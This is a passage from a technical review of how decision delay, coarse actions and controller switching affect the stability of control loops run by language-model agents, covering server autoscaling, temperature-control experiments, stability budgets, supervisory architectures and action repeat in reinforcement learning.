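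If an agent observes only every $T$ seconds, it may not detect a crossing until up to $T$ seconds after it happens. This delays the change of command by the same amount, so the amplitude can reach $U(\tau+T)$. An agent that finishes each decision before observing again has $T = \tau$, so its amplitude can reach $2U\tau$, twice the value with continuous observation.

A common remedy for frequent switching is *hysteresis*: the agent starts pushing down only when it sees the deviation above $+h$, and starts pushing up only when it sees it below $-h$. The delay now begins at the edge of the band, so the deviation peaks at $h + U\tau$. From one peak to the other the plant travels $2(h+U\tau)$ at speed $U$, which gives

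$$\text{amplitude} = h + U\tau, \qquad \text{period} = 4\left(\tau + \frac{h}{U}\right).$$

Hysteresis therefore makes switching rarer and the swings larger. It is useful when each switch uses a lot of resources or when noisy measurements would otherwise trigger needless switches, but it does not reduce the delay. Setting a minimum time between switches has a similar trade-off.

A third action, doing nothing, can end the oscillation altogether if the plant stays where the agent leaves it. Suppose the agent stops pushing whenever it sees a deviation between $-h$ and $+h$. After the plant enters this band, it moves on by at most $U(\tau+T)$ before the stop takes effect, so it comes to rest inside the band if

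$$2h > U(\tau+T).$$

With a narrower band of inaction, the state may cross the band, leave on the far side, and then return. *Unimodal self-oscillations and their sign-symmetry for discrete-time relay feedback systems* (2026) gives examples in which a loop with a band of inaction and a delay can sustain several different oscillations, and the starting state determines which one appears.

### Adding and removing servers

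Language models already help decide how many servers a program runs on. *ORACL* (2026), for instance, uses their step-by-step reasoning to scale services made of many small programs. According to *LA-IMR* (2025), automatic scaling that reacts when a measurement crosses a threshold typically lags by 60 to 120 seconds.

If the agent in the earlier example, whose cluster needs ten machines, adds or removes one machine every 30 seconds using information that is 60 seconds old, then $U\tau = 2$ and the cluster swings between eight and twelve machines with a period of four minutes. The table varies one thing at a time and, for simplicity, treats the number of machines as continuous.

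| Case | Largest shortage | Largest surplus | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 60 s, continuous observation | 2 | 2 | 4 min |
| Delay of 120 s | 4 | 4 | 8 min |
| One observation every 30 s | up to 3 | up to 3 | up to 6 min |
| Hysteresis of one machine either way | 3 | 3 | 6 min |
| One machine per minute instead of two | 1 | 1 | 4 min |
| Demand growing by one machine per minute | 3 | 1 | 5 min 20 s |

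In the last case, demand rises while the agent is still removing machines, so the shortage grows at the rate of removal plus the rate at which demand rises. With the same delay, the same agent runs short by three machines instead of two.

Halving the step size halves the swing but also slows the response. If demand suddenly rises by five machines, the agent takes five minutes to add them instead of two and a half. Fridman, Fridman and Shustin avoid this tradeoff in *Steady Modes in Relay Control Systems with Time Delay and Periodic Disturbances* by changing the step size during operation. Their controller starts with strong commands, uses past zero crossings to predict the next one, and weakens its commands then, when the deviation is close to zero. Each repetition shrinks the oscillation by a constant factor, as long as the prediction is accurate enough. Engineers have used the method to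 steady the fingers of an underwater manipulator.

An agent can also order capacity to match the load expected when that capacity will be ready. This matters most for servers that run language models, since a new server must first load 14 to 140 gigabytes of model weights. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) compared, on a real cluster, a scaler that reacts to present load with one that looks ahead to cover the start-up delay. Looking ahead cut the share of requests that waited too long for their first token from 63.5 to 3.7 percent. More elaborate forecasting methods added little or made results worse. The test measured lateness, not oscillation, but it supports the view that the delay is the main problem. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) summarises a survey of 60 studies of scaling by machine learning that also supports this view, with slow actuation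 and stale measurements as the main unsolved problems.

Oscillation is hard to recognise in such data because a good scaler also changes the number of servers often. *Learning to Remember* (2026) tracks *churn*, a measure of how much a scaler changes the number of running copies. Its own scaler, trained by reinforcement learning, had an average churn of 929, largely because it added capacity promptly during bursts of traffic. Another scaler had a churn of more than 2,200 and scored worse overall. Telling a limit cycle from a prompt response therefore requires comparing the changes with the load, not just measuring churn.

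### When the plant runs away

An unstable plant adds its own growth to every overshoot. With the growth rate $a$ from before and the same two commands, the plant obeys

$$\dot x(t) = a\,x(t) - U\,\operatorname{sign}\,x(t-\tau).$$

When the deviation crosses zero, the old command pushes it outward for another $\tau$ seconds. Solving $\dot x = ax + U$ from zero gives the peak:

$$x_{\text{peak}} = \frac{U}{a}\left(e^{a\tau}-1\right).$$

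The peak stays below the point of no return, $U/a$, only if $e^{a\tau} < 2$, or

$$a\tau < \ln 2 .$$

So the delay must be shorter than the doubling time, the same condition as for the sequential agent with a fixed gain. The oscillation also slows down near the limit, because the plant barely moves when its growth almost cancels the command. Its period is

$$2\tau + \frac{2}{a}\ln\frac{1}{2-e^{a\tau}} .$$

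A bounded cycle also requires a suitable start. In the worst case the old command first pushes the wrong way for $\tau$ seconds, and Fridman and colleagues show that the plant is then certain to recover only from deviations below $(U/a)(2e^{-a\tau}-1)$. For a plant with a doubling time of 2 seconds and a point of no return at 1 metre, this gives:

| Delay | Swing to each side | Period | Largest safe starting deviation |
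|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 19 cm | 2.2 s | 68 cm |
| 1.0 s | 41 cm | 5.1 s | 41 cm |
| 1.5 s | 68 cm | 9.6 s | 19 cm |
| 1.9 s | 93 cm | 19.3 s | 3.5 cm |
| 2.0 s | runs away | none | none |

The last column also gives the upper limit for a hysteresis band. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, an agent that waits until it sees a deviation of 20 centimetres before it reverses will lose control of the plant. Smaller steps don't help here as they did with the servers. Halving $U$ halves the swing, but it also halves the largest deviation the agent can recover from, so the plant can withstand only half as large a shock.

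With sampling, a crossing can occur just after an observation, and the loop stays bounded in that case only if the tighter condition $a(\tau+T) < \ln 2$ holds. A sequential agent with two actions therefore needs a plant whose doubling time is at least twice the agent's latency, or 17.6 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, which takes 8.8 seconds per decision.

If the plant must stay within 50 centimetres of its target, the loop is safe at delays of 0.5 and 1 second, although it never stops oscillating. At 1.5 seconds the oscillation is still bounded, but it crosses the limit in every cycle. At 2 seconds the deviation grows without bound. A shorter delay or a larger distance between the target and the limit can keep a bounded oscillation from crossing the limit, but if the plant diverges, extra distance only postpones the crossing.

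In a real plant, crossing a limit may start the divergence. If the cluster's eight machines can't carry the load, failed requests return as retries and add to it. A plant that previously drifted only when disturbed then starts to diverge exponentially, with a doubling time.

In simulations of a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm, lengthening the controller's sampling interval by 5 percent was enough to turn a bounded oscillation into a fall. Abbasciano, Endrész and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System*, kept the gains fixed as they lengthened the interval. At 30.8 milliseconds the pendulum wobbled but stayed up. At 31.6 milliseconds the outcome depended on the starting state, and of three simulated runs, one stayed up and two fell. By 32.3 milliseconds the wobble had become unstable. The controller could vary its force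 continuously in these runs, so stability can be lost this suddenly even when the controller is not limited to a few actions.

### How many actions are enough

A controller with only two commands of fixed strength is crude. A more sophisticated one could store its past commands and vary what each choice means. The *data-rate theorem* gives the number of choices that even the best such controller needs.

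Suppose the agent knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$. By the next decision the plant stretches this interval to $e^{aT}w$. If the agent has $M$ distinguishable actions, it can divide the interval into $M$ parts and use a different command to move each part back to the middle. Each part then has a width of $e^{aT}w/M$, which is smaller than $w$ only if

$$M > e^{aT}.$$

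With fewer actions, the uncertainty grows at every step under any strategy. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the number of actions is fixed, the minimum is one more than the whole-number part of $e^{aT}$. Two actions are therefore enough for any plant whose uncontrolled state less than doubles between decisions. Nair and Evans had already proved that about $\log_2 e^{aT}$ bits per decision suffice on average if the number of actions may vary from step to step.

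*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) states the requirement as a data rate above $\log_2 e^{aT}$ bits per observation, which equals $T$ divided by the doubling time. The agent's choices must therefore supply more than one bit per doubling time, either with two actions at short intervals or with many actions at long ones. If deviations double every 2 seconds, an agent that decides every half second needs two actions, one that takes 8.8 seconds needs 22, and one that takes 19 seconds needs 725. The six commands in the game Temple would be enough only for plants whose deviations grow less than sixfold between decisions.

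More actions than the minimum reduce the size of the remaining deviations. If outside shocks add at most $B$ per interval, $M$ evenly spaced actions can keep the deviation within

$$\frac{B}{1 - e^{aT}/M}.$$

If a plant's state grows by half between decisions, the bound is $4B$ with two actions and $1.6B$ with four. If it grows by a factor of 1.9, the bound with two actions is $20B$. Such a loop is stable by the theorem's standard but might be far from safe.

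A fixed list of commands, however long, fails if the shocks have no upper limit, because a shock will eventually carry the plant beyond the range the commands were designed for. The method of Kostina and colleagues therefore occasionally uses a decision to check whether the deviation is still within the assumed bounds. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger intervals for the plant, then scales up its commands to match. They prove only that the average deviation stays finite, and they assume that commands can be as strong as necessary.

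The number of actions seldom limits a language model that can write numbers, because a three-digit command already offers a thousand choices. The theorem matters more for interfaces that reduce the model's answer to "scale up" or "scale down", and for supervisors that can only switch an agent off and on. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to constant delays without raising the minimum number of actions, but shocks can still grow for the whole delay, and adding more commands can't compensate for that growth.

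### Rounding and irregular motion

Even a controller with many commands becomes coarse near its target, where the deviation is smaller than the finest reading or the smallest command. Haller and Stépán (1996), in *Micro-Chaos in Digital Control*, studied what happens there. Their controller samples an unstable plant every $\Delta t$ seconds, rounds each reading toward zero to a multiple of a step $h$, and holds its correction until the next sample. With $x_j$ as the deviation at sample $j$, the motion follows

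$$x_{j+1} = \alpha x_j - \beta h\,\operatorname{Int}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{h}\right), \qquad \alpha = e^{a\Delta t},$$

where Int drops the fraction and $\beta$ measures the strength of the correction.

With $\alpha = 1.8$ and $\beta = 1.4$, exact readings would make each deviation 0.4 times the last, and the plant would soon settle. With rounding, any deviation below one step reads as zero, so the controller does nothing and the deviation grows. Once it exceeds a step, the correction pushes it back, but never exactly to zero. If the deviation starts at half a step, its successive values are 0.50, 0.90, 1.62, 1.52, 1.33, 0.99, 1.79, 1.81, 1.86, 1.96, 2.12, 1.02 and 0.43 steps. If it starts at 0.51 steps, it is 0.73 steps after the sixth decision, compared with 1.79 in the first run.

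Haller and Stépán proved that this motion is chaotic for a large set of parameters, meaning that it stays within bounds, never settles, and magnifies tiny differences in the starting state. They call it micro-chaos because its size is proportional to the rounding step. Abbasciano and colleagues found the same kind of motion in a real pendulum sampled every 20 milliseconds. Neighbouring motions separated exponentially while the pendulum stayed near upright. Sampling can also make an on-off controller behave irregularly even when its measurements aren't rounded. *Transition from stable orbit to chaotic dynamics in hybrid systems* (2009) gives an example in which a regular cycle became chaotic when the controller could switch only at sampling instants. For short sampling intervals, the size of the irregularity was proportional to the interval.

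Rounding a controller's readings sometimes helps. In *Quantization improves stabilization of dynamical systems with delayed feedback*, Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017) simulated a delayed loop whose gain was three times the plant's growth rate, too high for its delay. The oscillation grew without limit when the readings were exact but stayed bounded when they were rounded, because the controller then ignored small deviations instead of overreacting to them. A smaller rounding step gave a smaller oscillation, but once the step was smaller than the initial deviation, the motion was no longer bounded. An agent that overreacts may therefore do better with readings in whole percentages than in decimals, provided that shocks stay small compared with the rounding step.

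### Language models controlling temperature

Control theory predicts that a slow language model with coarse commands will oscillate. Experiments have found oscillation, but they don't show that delay caused it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five models control the temperature of a box with sides of 50 to 60 centimetres for about six hours. Every 60 seconds, the model read the temperature and the target, then set the heater to one of 21 levels and turned the fan on or off.

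The mid-sized Mistral 7B followed changes in the target 15 to 20 minutes late and used the heater in sudden bursts. The larger Qwen-3 14B had an average error of only 0.086°C, although the temperature often went slightly above and below the target. When the prompt told the models to use the fan as little as possible, GPT-4o's control oscillated more, and the smallest model, Gemma-3 1B, switched both devices erratically. All five models acted at the same 60-second steps, so the sampling interval can't explain why some did much worse than others. The smaller models often got the effects of the heater and fan wrong, and sometimes predicted that the fan would warm the box.

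Prediction helped, as the theory suggests. When Qwen-3 could simulate a plan for the next ten minutes before acting, it overshot less and ran the heater at lower power. But the simulator also supplied knowledge of physics that a model may lack, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the earlier overshoot came from acting on old information.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) comes closer to testing delay. Its agent controlled two small laboratory heaters, and separate checking steps could send its proposals back for revision. Decisions took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, on the real heaters. They averaged 12 seconds on a simulated copy that paused while the model computed. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference mainly to the real temperature changing during the checks, so that the proposal no longer fitted and the agent had to revise it again,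 which added further delay.

With GPT-3.5 as the model, the average error was 1.03 degrees on the real heaters and 0.62 on the paused copy. A conventional controller, which has no such latency, also did worse on the real heaters (0.76 degrees against 0.21), so the difference can't be attributed to latency alone. GPT-3.5's error exceeded the conventional controller's by less on the real heaters (0.27 degrees) than on the paused copy (0.41). GPT-3.5 also predicted the physics poorly. In one comparison, its forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high.

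Oscillation isn't inevitable either. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) reports simulations in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to follow temperature-control rules, brought the temperature to its target from every starting point tested. Temperature is usually easy to control, though, because a heated box left alone drifts toward room temperature.

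None of these experiments varied the delay while keeping the model, the plant and the instructions the same. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback*, using an electronic circuit that imitated a network of 100 interacting species. With the sparsest connections, the voltage was steady at a delay of 0.16 time units and oscillated at 0.18, the threshold their theory had predicted. Longer delays produced larger oscillations.

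For language models, the link between delay and oscillation is therefore still a prediction, but it is easy to test. If an agent with two commands oscillates because it acts late, doubling the action age should double both the amplitude and the period on a plant that only drifts. If the agent oscillates because it misunderstands the fan, the oscillation should persist even when the clock stops during every decision.

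## Control models written for language model agents

The calculations so far treat the agent as a fixed rule that turns observations into commands. A language model agent can also change the rule while the plant is running. It may retune a controller, switch to a different one, add a tool to its workflow or reinterpret its goal. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) calculates how much of this change a control loop can tolerate before it may become unstable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the field and recommends that the model only supervise a faster controller.

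### Authority over the rule

Eslami and Yu define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller during operation, and they distinguish five levels. At the first level, the agent carries out a fixed policy. At the second, it can adjust the controller's parameters. At the third, it can choose among ready-made controllers and tools. At the fourth, it can rearrange the workflow, for example by inserting a trajectory planner between the sensor and the motor. At the fifth, it can revise the goal and design new controllers.

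Each of these powers takes time to exercise, and Eslami and Yu add the times up:

$$\tau_{\text{tot}} = \tau_u + \tau_\theta + \tau_z + \tau_\sigma + \tau_c + \tau_\zeta .$$

The terms are the delays for computing a command, updating parameters, waiting for tools, selecting a controller, rearranging the workflow and revising the goal. The maximum of their sum is $\bar\tau$.

A less familiar danger is that two controllers can each stabilise a plant on their own, yet make it unstable when an agent alternates between them. Many controllers let the deviation grow briefly before they reduce it, so if the agent keeps switching before the reduction begins, the deviation keeps growing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) sketches a similar problem among software agents. One agent requests more servers and another adds them. A security agent mistakes the new, unsigned machines for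 intruders and has them isolated, so the first agent requests more. This repeats until a budget agent refuses to pay and everything stops.

### How slowly an agent must switch

The proof uses a separate *Lyapunov function* $V$ for each controller. $V$ is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else and comparable to the square of the deviation. While one controller runs without delay, its $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$ per second. Delay lowers this minimum rate to $\gamma - \beta\bar\tau$, where $\beta$ measures how sensitive the loop is to delay. At a switch, the new controller's $V$ may be up to $\nu$ times as large as the old one's.

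If the agent switches every $\tau_a$ seconds on average, each such period multiplies $V$ by at most $\nu e^{-(\gamma-\beta\bar\tau)\tau_a}$. The deviation dies out if this factor is below 1, which requires $\gamma > \beta\bar\tau$ and

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma-\beta\bar\tau}.$$

In their simulations, Eslami and Yu use $\gamma = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$ and $\beta = 2.5$, with time in seconds. Without delay, the agent must stay with each controller for at least 1.3 seconds on average. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this minimum to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. If the delay exceeds 0.24 seconds, no switching rate meets the condition.

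Those delays are too short for most language models, so this example uses a plant a hundred times slower, with $\gamma = 0.00609$ and $\beta = 0.00025$. The agent issues the commands itself and takes 8.8 seconds per model call, as in the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra. A tool that runs for 2 seconds adds 10.8 seconds to the decision because it requires an extra model call.

| Work per decision | Total delay | $\gamma-\beta\bar\tau$ per second | Shortest average time between switches |
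|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 8.8 s | 0.00389 | 3 min 23 s |
| With one tool call | 19.6 s | 0.00119 | 11 min 3 s |
| With two tool calls in a row | 30.4 s | −0.00151 | none |

The first tool call roughly doubles the delay but more than triples the required time between switches, because little of the margin is left. If the agent also retunes its controller as it goes, it uses up more of the same margin. The general condition is

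$$\beta\bar\tau + L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + s\ln\nu_s + r\ln\nu_r < \gamma .$$

Here $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the agent changes parameters, and $L_\theta$ measures how strongly those changes affect $V$. The corresponding quantities for goals and other design choices are $\eta$ and $L_d$. The last two terms account for switching controllers, which the agent does $s$ times per second on average, and rearranging the workflow, which it does $r$ times per second on average. Each switch can multiply $V$ by at most $\nu_s$, and each rearrangement by at most $\nu_r$. Eslami and Yu call this inequality a *stability budget*. In the example with one tool call, a retuning term of 0.0005 per second would lengthen the required time between switches from 11 minutes to 19. When separate agents control separate terms, none of them can check the total alone, so Eslami and Yu propose that they share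 a budget or answer to a common supervisor.

Hysteresis can enforce the wait. Suppose the agent chooses between two controllers by a score, switching one way at $+h$ and back at $-h$. If the score can change by at most $M$ per second, it needs at least

$$\frac{2h}{M}$$

seconds to cross the band, and this is a guaranteed minimum time between switches. If the score is a temperature difference that changes by at most 0.01 degrees per second, the agent without tools needs a band of about 1 degree either way. With one tool call, it needs 3.3 degrees.

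The rule needs a score that changes smoothly, but a language model's preference between two strategies can reverse from one call to the next on the same prompt. A timer in the surrounding program is more dependable, though it also keeps the agent from abandoning a controller that has stopped working, for example after a motor fault. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that every available controller stabilises the plant.

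### The model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan start from a division of labour that is also common in robots. A fast conventional controller, whose stability engineers have proved, issues the commands. The language model only sets its parameters $\theta$, such as targets, limits and gains, at times $t_k$ that are seconds or minutes apart:

$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\,\theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}.$$

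This rule uses the current state $x(t)$, and only the settings are old. Du and Chan then compare the connection between model and controller to an unreliable network, which control engineers already have methods for handling.

| Behaviour of the model | Counterpart in a network | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Delay | Stability tests that take the length of the delay into account |
| Timeout or failed call | Lost packet; the old settings stay in force | Statistical models of packet loss |
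| Numbers written as tokens | Rounding | Analysis of control with rounded signals |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Corrupted message, treated as a bounded disturbance | Analysis of how far disturbances move the state |
| Calls at irregular times | Sampling triggered by events | Rules for when to take the next sample |

A wrong answer that changes the settings by an error $\delta$ changes the command by at most $L_\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $L_\kappa$ measures how strongly the command depends on the settings. Many well-designed loops are *input-to-state stable*, meaning that a bounded disturbance moves the state by only a bounded amount. If the fast loop has this property and $\delta$ is bounded, the state should stay within a range that depends on the size of the error and the time between calls.

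Du and Chan call this statement "a design template, not a theorem". Anyone who uses it must prove both conditions for a particular controller and model, and Du and Chan found almost no published work that proves both.

Control models written for language model agents group existing systems by the language model's role and the guarantee that remains. If the model works only at design time, for instance by writing code for a factory controller, the guarantee is strong because engineers can verify the result with conventional tools before it runs. If the model supervises a controller, the inner loop remains stable as long as a filter checks the settings the model chooses. If the model chooses the actions directly, there is usually only evidence from trials, and safety depends on an external check.

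*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (Li, Vaccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of this kind, built for computing tasks spread over local machines and the cloud. A small language model reads an operator's request and picks settings from lists of three to five permitted values. After a validator checks the settings, a conventional controller acts on them every second, so the model's latency never delays a command. But the settings stay in force until someone issues a new request or declares that conditions have changed. If prices or workloads drift unnoticed, the controller still reacts within a second, but it uses settings that may be days old.

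### Wrong answers as bounded disturbances

Du and Chan concede that nobody can yet bound a language model's error in general. A model can be just as confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities don't show its error rate. Their formula therefore bounds only the probability of a large error in a single call. Even if only one call in a thousand produces such an error, a program that calls the model every 10 seconds will average eight or nine a day.

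Errors can also be systematic rather than random. In the temperature experiments described earlier, small models sometimes predicted that a fan would warm the box. A model that makes this prediction turns the fan off when the box is too hot, so its error depends on the deviation and always makes it worse. This is a gain with the wrong sign, which can destabilise a loop. Other errors, such as selecting the wrong operating mode, have no size, so they cannot be represented as a small $\delta$ that produces a small change in the command.

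The practical answer is to limit what the model can do. A program can reject any setting outside an approved range, which bounds the error however poor the model's output. Du and Chan also describe *safety filters*, programs that change a command only as much as needed to keep the state inside a region declared safe. Without such a filter, a stable controller will follow an unsafe target, such as 50 km/h on a street where only 30 km/h is safe.

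In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) tested limits of this sort on a load balancer, the program that distributes requests among servers. Every 10 seconds a language model could change how much traffic each server received. It could take at most three actions, withdraw at most one server and change any server's weight by at most 50 points out of 100. One server in three was permanently faulty and failed 5 percent of its requests. Models with more than about 3 billion active parameters cut the errors users saw by about 88 percent. Smaller models were mostly unreliable, and some did worse than the load balancer did without a model.

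The limits did not make bad decisions harmless, because they restrict each step but not the total. At one withdrawal every 10 seconds, a model could take all nine servers in the largest test out of service in 90 seconds unless another rule stopped it. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of delay, since the faults were permanent and withdrawing a bad server was as correct after a minute as after a second.

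Du and Chan regard slow supervision as the arrangement for which engineers can currently prove guarantees, but they don't rule out moving the model into the fast loop. That would require faster models, a certified filter that still ensures stability, and a bound on the model's error, which has not yet been established.

### A longest delay

Eslami and Yu's condition uses the largest delay that ever occurs, and language model services rarely have a usable maximum. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, measured three open models on a single graphics processor under controlled conditions. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the median time to first token was between 0.09 and 0.75 seconds, but 1% of requests took longer than 6.1 to 8.7 seconds, depending on the model. Load had an even larger effect. Across all prompt lengths, the median was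 0.09 seconds with 200 simultaneous users and 12 seconds with 500.

The answers were 512 tokens long. At the measured speeds, each takes about 7 seconds to generate under the lightest load. Under the heaviest load, with 1,000 users, generation takes about 34 seconds, after a median wait of 18.5 seconds. The slow plant in the example above tolerates a delay of at most 24 seconds, so the same agent could pass the test under light load and fail it under heavy load.

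The ratio of slow to typical waiting times can also mislead. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), the slowest 5 percent of requests to the serving program SGLang waited at least 16 times as long as the median request. For its competitor vLLM in its default configuration, the ratio was 1.7, but only because a growing queue had delayed nearly every request. The slowest 5 percent of vLLM requests waited 79 seconds or more.

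A program can impose an upper limit on delay by discarding answers that miss a deadline. A long delay then becomes a lost packet, the second row of Du and Chan's table, and a fast controller under a supervisor continues with its old settings. Queues make answers late together, but the simplest model of packet loss treats each loss as independent. Under that model, ten losses in a row are almost impossible if one answer in a hundred is late. In the test by Olympio and colleagues with 500 users, more than half the answers would have missed a 10-second deadline, probably in long runs.

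The designer can also shorten the models' answers. When Chauhan and Pendyala turned on reasoning mode, the models used about ten times as many tokens, took longer than the 10-second interval to make decisions, and became less effective.

### Measuring the constants

Some quantities in the stability budget are properties of the plant and its conventional controllers. Engineers with good equations for both can calculate $\gamma$ and $\nu$ and estimate $\beta$. A program can impose others by limiting how fast the agent changes parameters and how often it switches, regardless of what the model outputs.

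Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounds on $L_\theta$, $L_d$ and the effects of delay may be hard to verify for a language model, and they leave methods for estimating them to future work. They also set interpretation errors to zero, so their theory doesn't cover an agent that misreads its instructions, even if it satisfies the budget. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* borrows an older theorem about switching and states that "nothing establishes" its assumptions for an agent.

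Measurements of a hosted model also go out of date. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared providers of the same open models over the last three months of 2025 and found that latency, throughput, prompt limits and error messages varied with the provider and over time. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers would have raised average throughput to about 90 percent above that of the developer's own service. A value of $\bar\tau$ therefore applies only to one provider at one time, so an agent's operator has to keep measuring it.

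### Loops that fail the test

A loop that satisfies the budget is stable if the assumptions hold. Eslami and Yu describe their main theorem as a conservative sufficient condition, so a loop that violates the budget may also be stable. The required time between switches depends partly on which Lyapunov functions the engineer finds. If one function works for all the controllers, then $\nu = 1$ and its logarithm is zero, so the agent may switch at any rate.

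*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) models a team of language models that discuss a problem until they agree, and a program that switches them between all-to-all communication and a ring that uses fewer resources. Both patterns shrink the same measure of disagreement, so switching between them does not reduce stability. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that messages arrive without delay and that each agent moves to a weighted average of the others' views.

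Eslami and Yu's simulations support the general trade-off, since longer delays required longer times between switches. The simulations used a simple rule, not a language model, to switch between two controllers. Two runs tested the whole budget. The run with a margin of +0.217 per second converged, and the run with a margin of −4.662 per second diverged. Two runs with margins so far apart can't show, as Eslami and Yu conclude, that the sign of the margin is a "reliable leading indicator of instability", because the doubtful cases lie near zero.

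Their equations contain a counterexample. They take $\gamma = 0.609$ from the slower controller alone and leave out a delayed term that is always part of the plant. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the deviation shrinks at only 0.10 per second, so $V$, which scales as the square of the deviation, can shrink at no more than 0.20 per second. If the other constants stay the same, the margin of the run that converged is about −0.19. The adapting parameter accounts for more than half of what is subtracted from $\gamma$ in the run that diverged, but it does not appear in the printed equation for the plant.

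The sum of delays is conservative in another way, and here the two frameworks seem to disagree. The fast plant from the simulations tolerates a delay of 0.24 seconds. Suppose a language model takes 10 seconds to choose its controller. The summed delay exceeds the limit, so by that measure the loop fails at once. In Du and Chan's arrangement, the loop can be stable because the conventional controllers still issue their commands on time.

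Separating the delays resolves the disagreement. The switching theorem holds for any sequence of switches that are far enough apart on average, including random ones, so stability doesn't depend on whether the agent chose a controller using old information. Only delay on the path from observation to command needs to count towards $\beta\bar\tau$. A late choice can still be unsafe, for example if the agent selects the controller for dry roads 10 seconds after the rain has begun. If the old controller no longer stabilises the plant, the limits on delay from the earlier sections also apply to the switch.

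## Reinforcement learning experiments on repeating actions

In the calculations so far, an agent gains little by deciding less often than it could. Yet designers of reinforcement learning agents, which learn from a numerical reward, routinely have them hold each chosen action for several steps. This is called action repeat, and it often raises the agents' scores. Most of the gain comes from how these agents learn, so the results have limited relevance to a language model that has finished training.

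### Every fourth frame

Much of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 games, which run at 60 frames a second. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play several of them from screen images in 2013, choosing a new action only about every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) say this was done to save computation. Many later programs kept the convention.

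Two years after DQN, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues tested much longer repeats in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015). In six games, they compared choosing a new action at every frame with frame skips of 20, 60 and 180, which hold each action for about a third of a second, one second and three seconds. They evolved small neural networks as agents over 200 generations, keeping and varying the most successful.

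| Game | Best frame skip of the four | Duration of each action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 1/60 s | 15.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 1/60 s | 34.2 |
| Q*Bert | 20 | about 0.35 s | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | about 1 s | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | about 1 s | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | about 3 s | 2,258 |

In Pong and Breakout the player has to put a paddle exactly where the ball will arrive, and Breakout agents with a skip of 180 always scored zero. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents did best when they made one decision every three seconds.

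Each score is the highest any agent reached in a single game by the last generation, averaged over five runs, so it shows what an agent can achieve with some luck. The best setting also depends on how the agent learns. An earlier evolved agent that chose a new action at every frame reached 2,508 in Seaquest, and DQN, which repeated each action for a short time, scored 4,092 in Beam Rider.

Skipping frames can also hide objects from an agent. Braylan and colleagues mention that the lasers in Space Invaders are invisible in every fourth frame, an example of the aliasing described earlier. According to Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021), Atari programs therefore commonly merge the last two frames of each repeat into one image.

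### Longer moves and fewer decisions

An agent that knows nothing yet has to try actions at random, and random actions that change every frame mostly cancel out. If an agent steps left or right at random each frame, its typical distance from the start after $n$ frames is $\sqrt{n}$ steps. If it repeats each choice for $k$ frames, the distance is $\sqrt{nk}$. After one minute of an Atari game, or 3,600 frames, the typical distance is 60 steps without repetition, 120 if each choice lasts four frames, and about 465 if each lasts one second.

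This kind of exploration stops altogether in the limit of very short steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved this in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* for the common scheme in which the agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally a random one. In that limit, the controlled system responds only to the average of these actions, so the agent follows the same path every time.

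Longer repeats help exploration only up to a point. In *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Sabbioni, Al Daire and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a randomly acting agent takes on average to get from one cell of a small grid to another. The maximum repeat length that gave the shortest time was different for each of the four grids they tested.

Repetition also shortens the chain of decisions between an action and its result. A learning agent usually discounts future rewards, so a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$ times its size, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps ahead. If it repeats each action four times, that period contains about 25 decisions, so fewer decisions could have caused a win or a loss.

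Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues put a number on this advantage. If an agent's estimates of long-term reward are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma^d}{1-\gamma^d}$$

compared with the best agent that repeats its actions $d$ times. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $198\epsilon$ without repetition and $49\epsilon$ with repeats of four.

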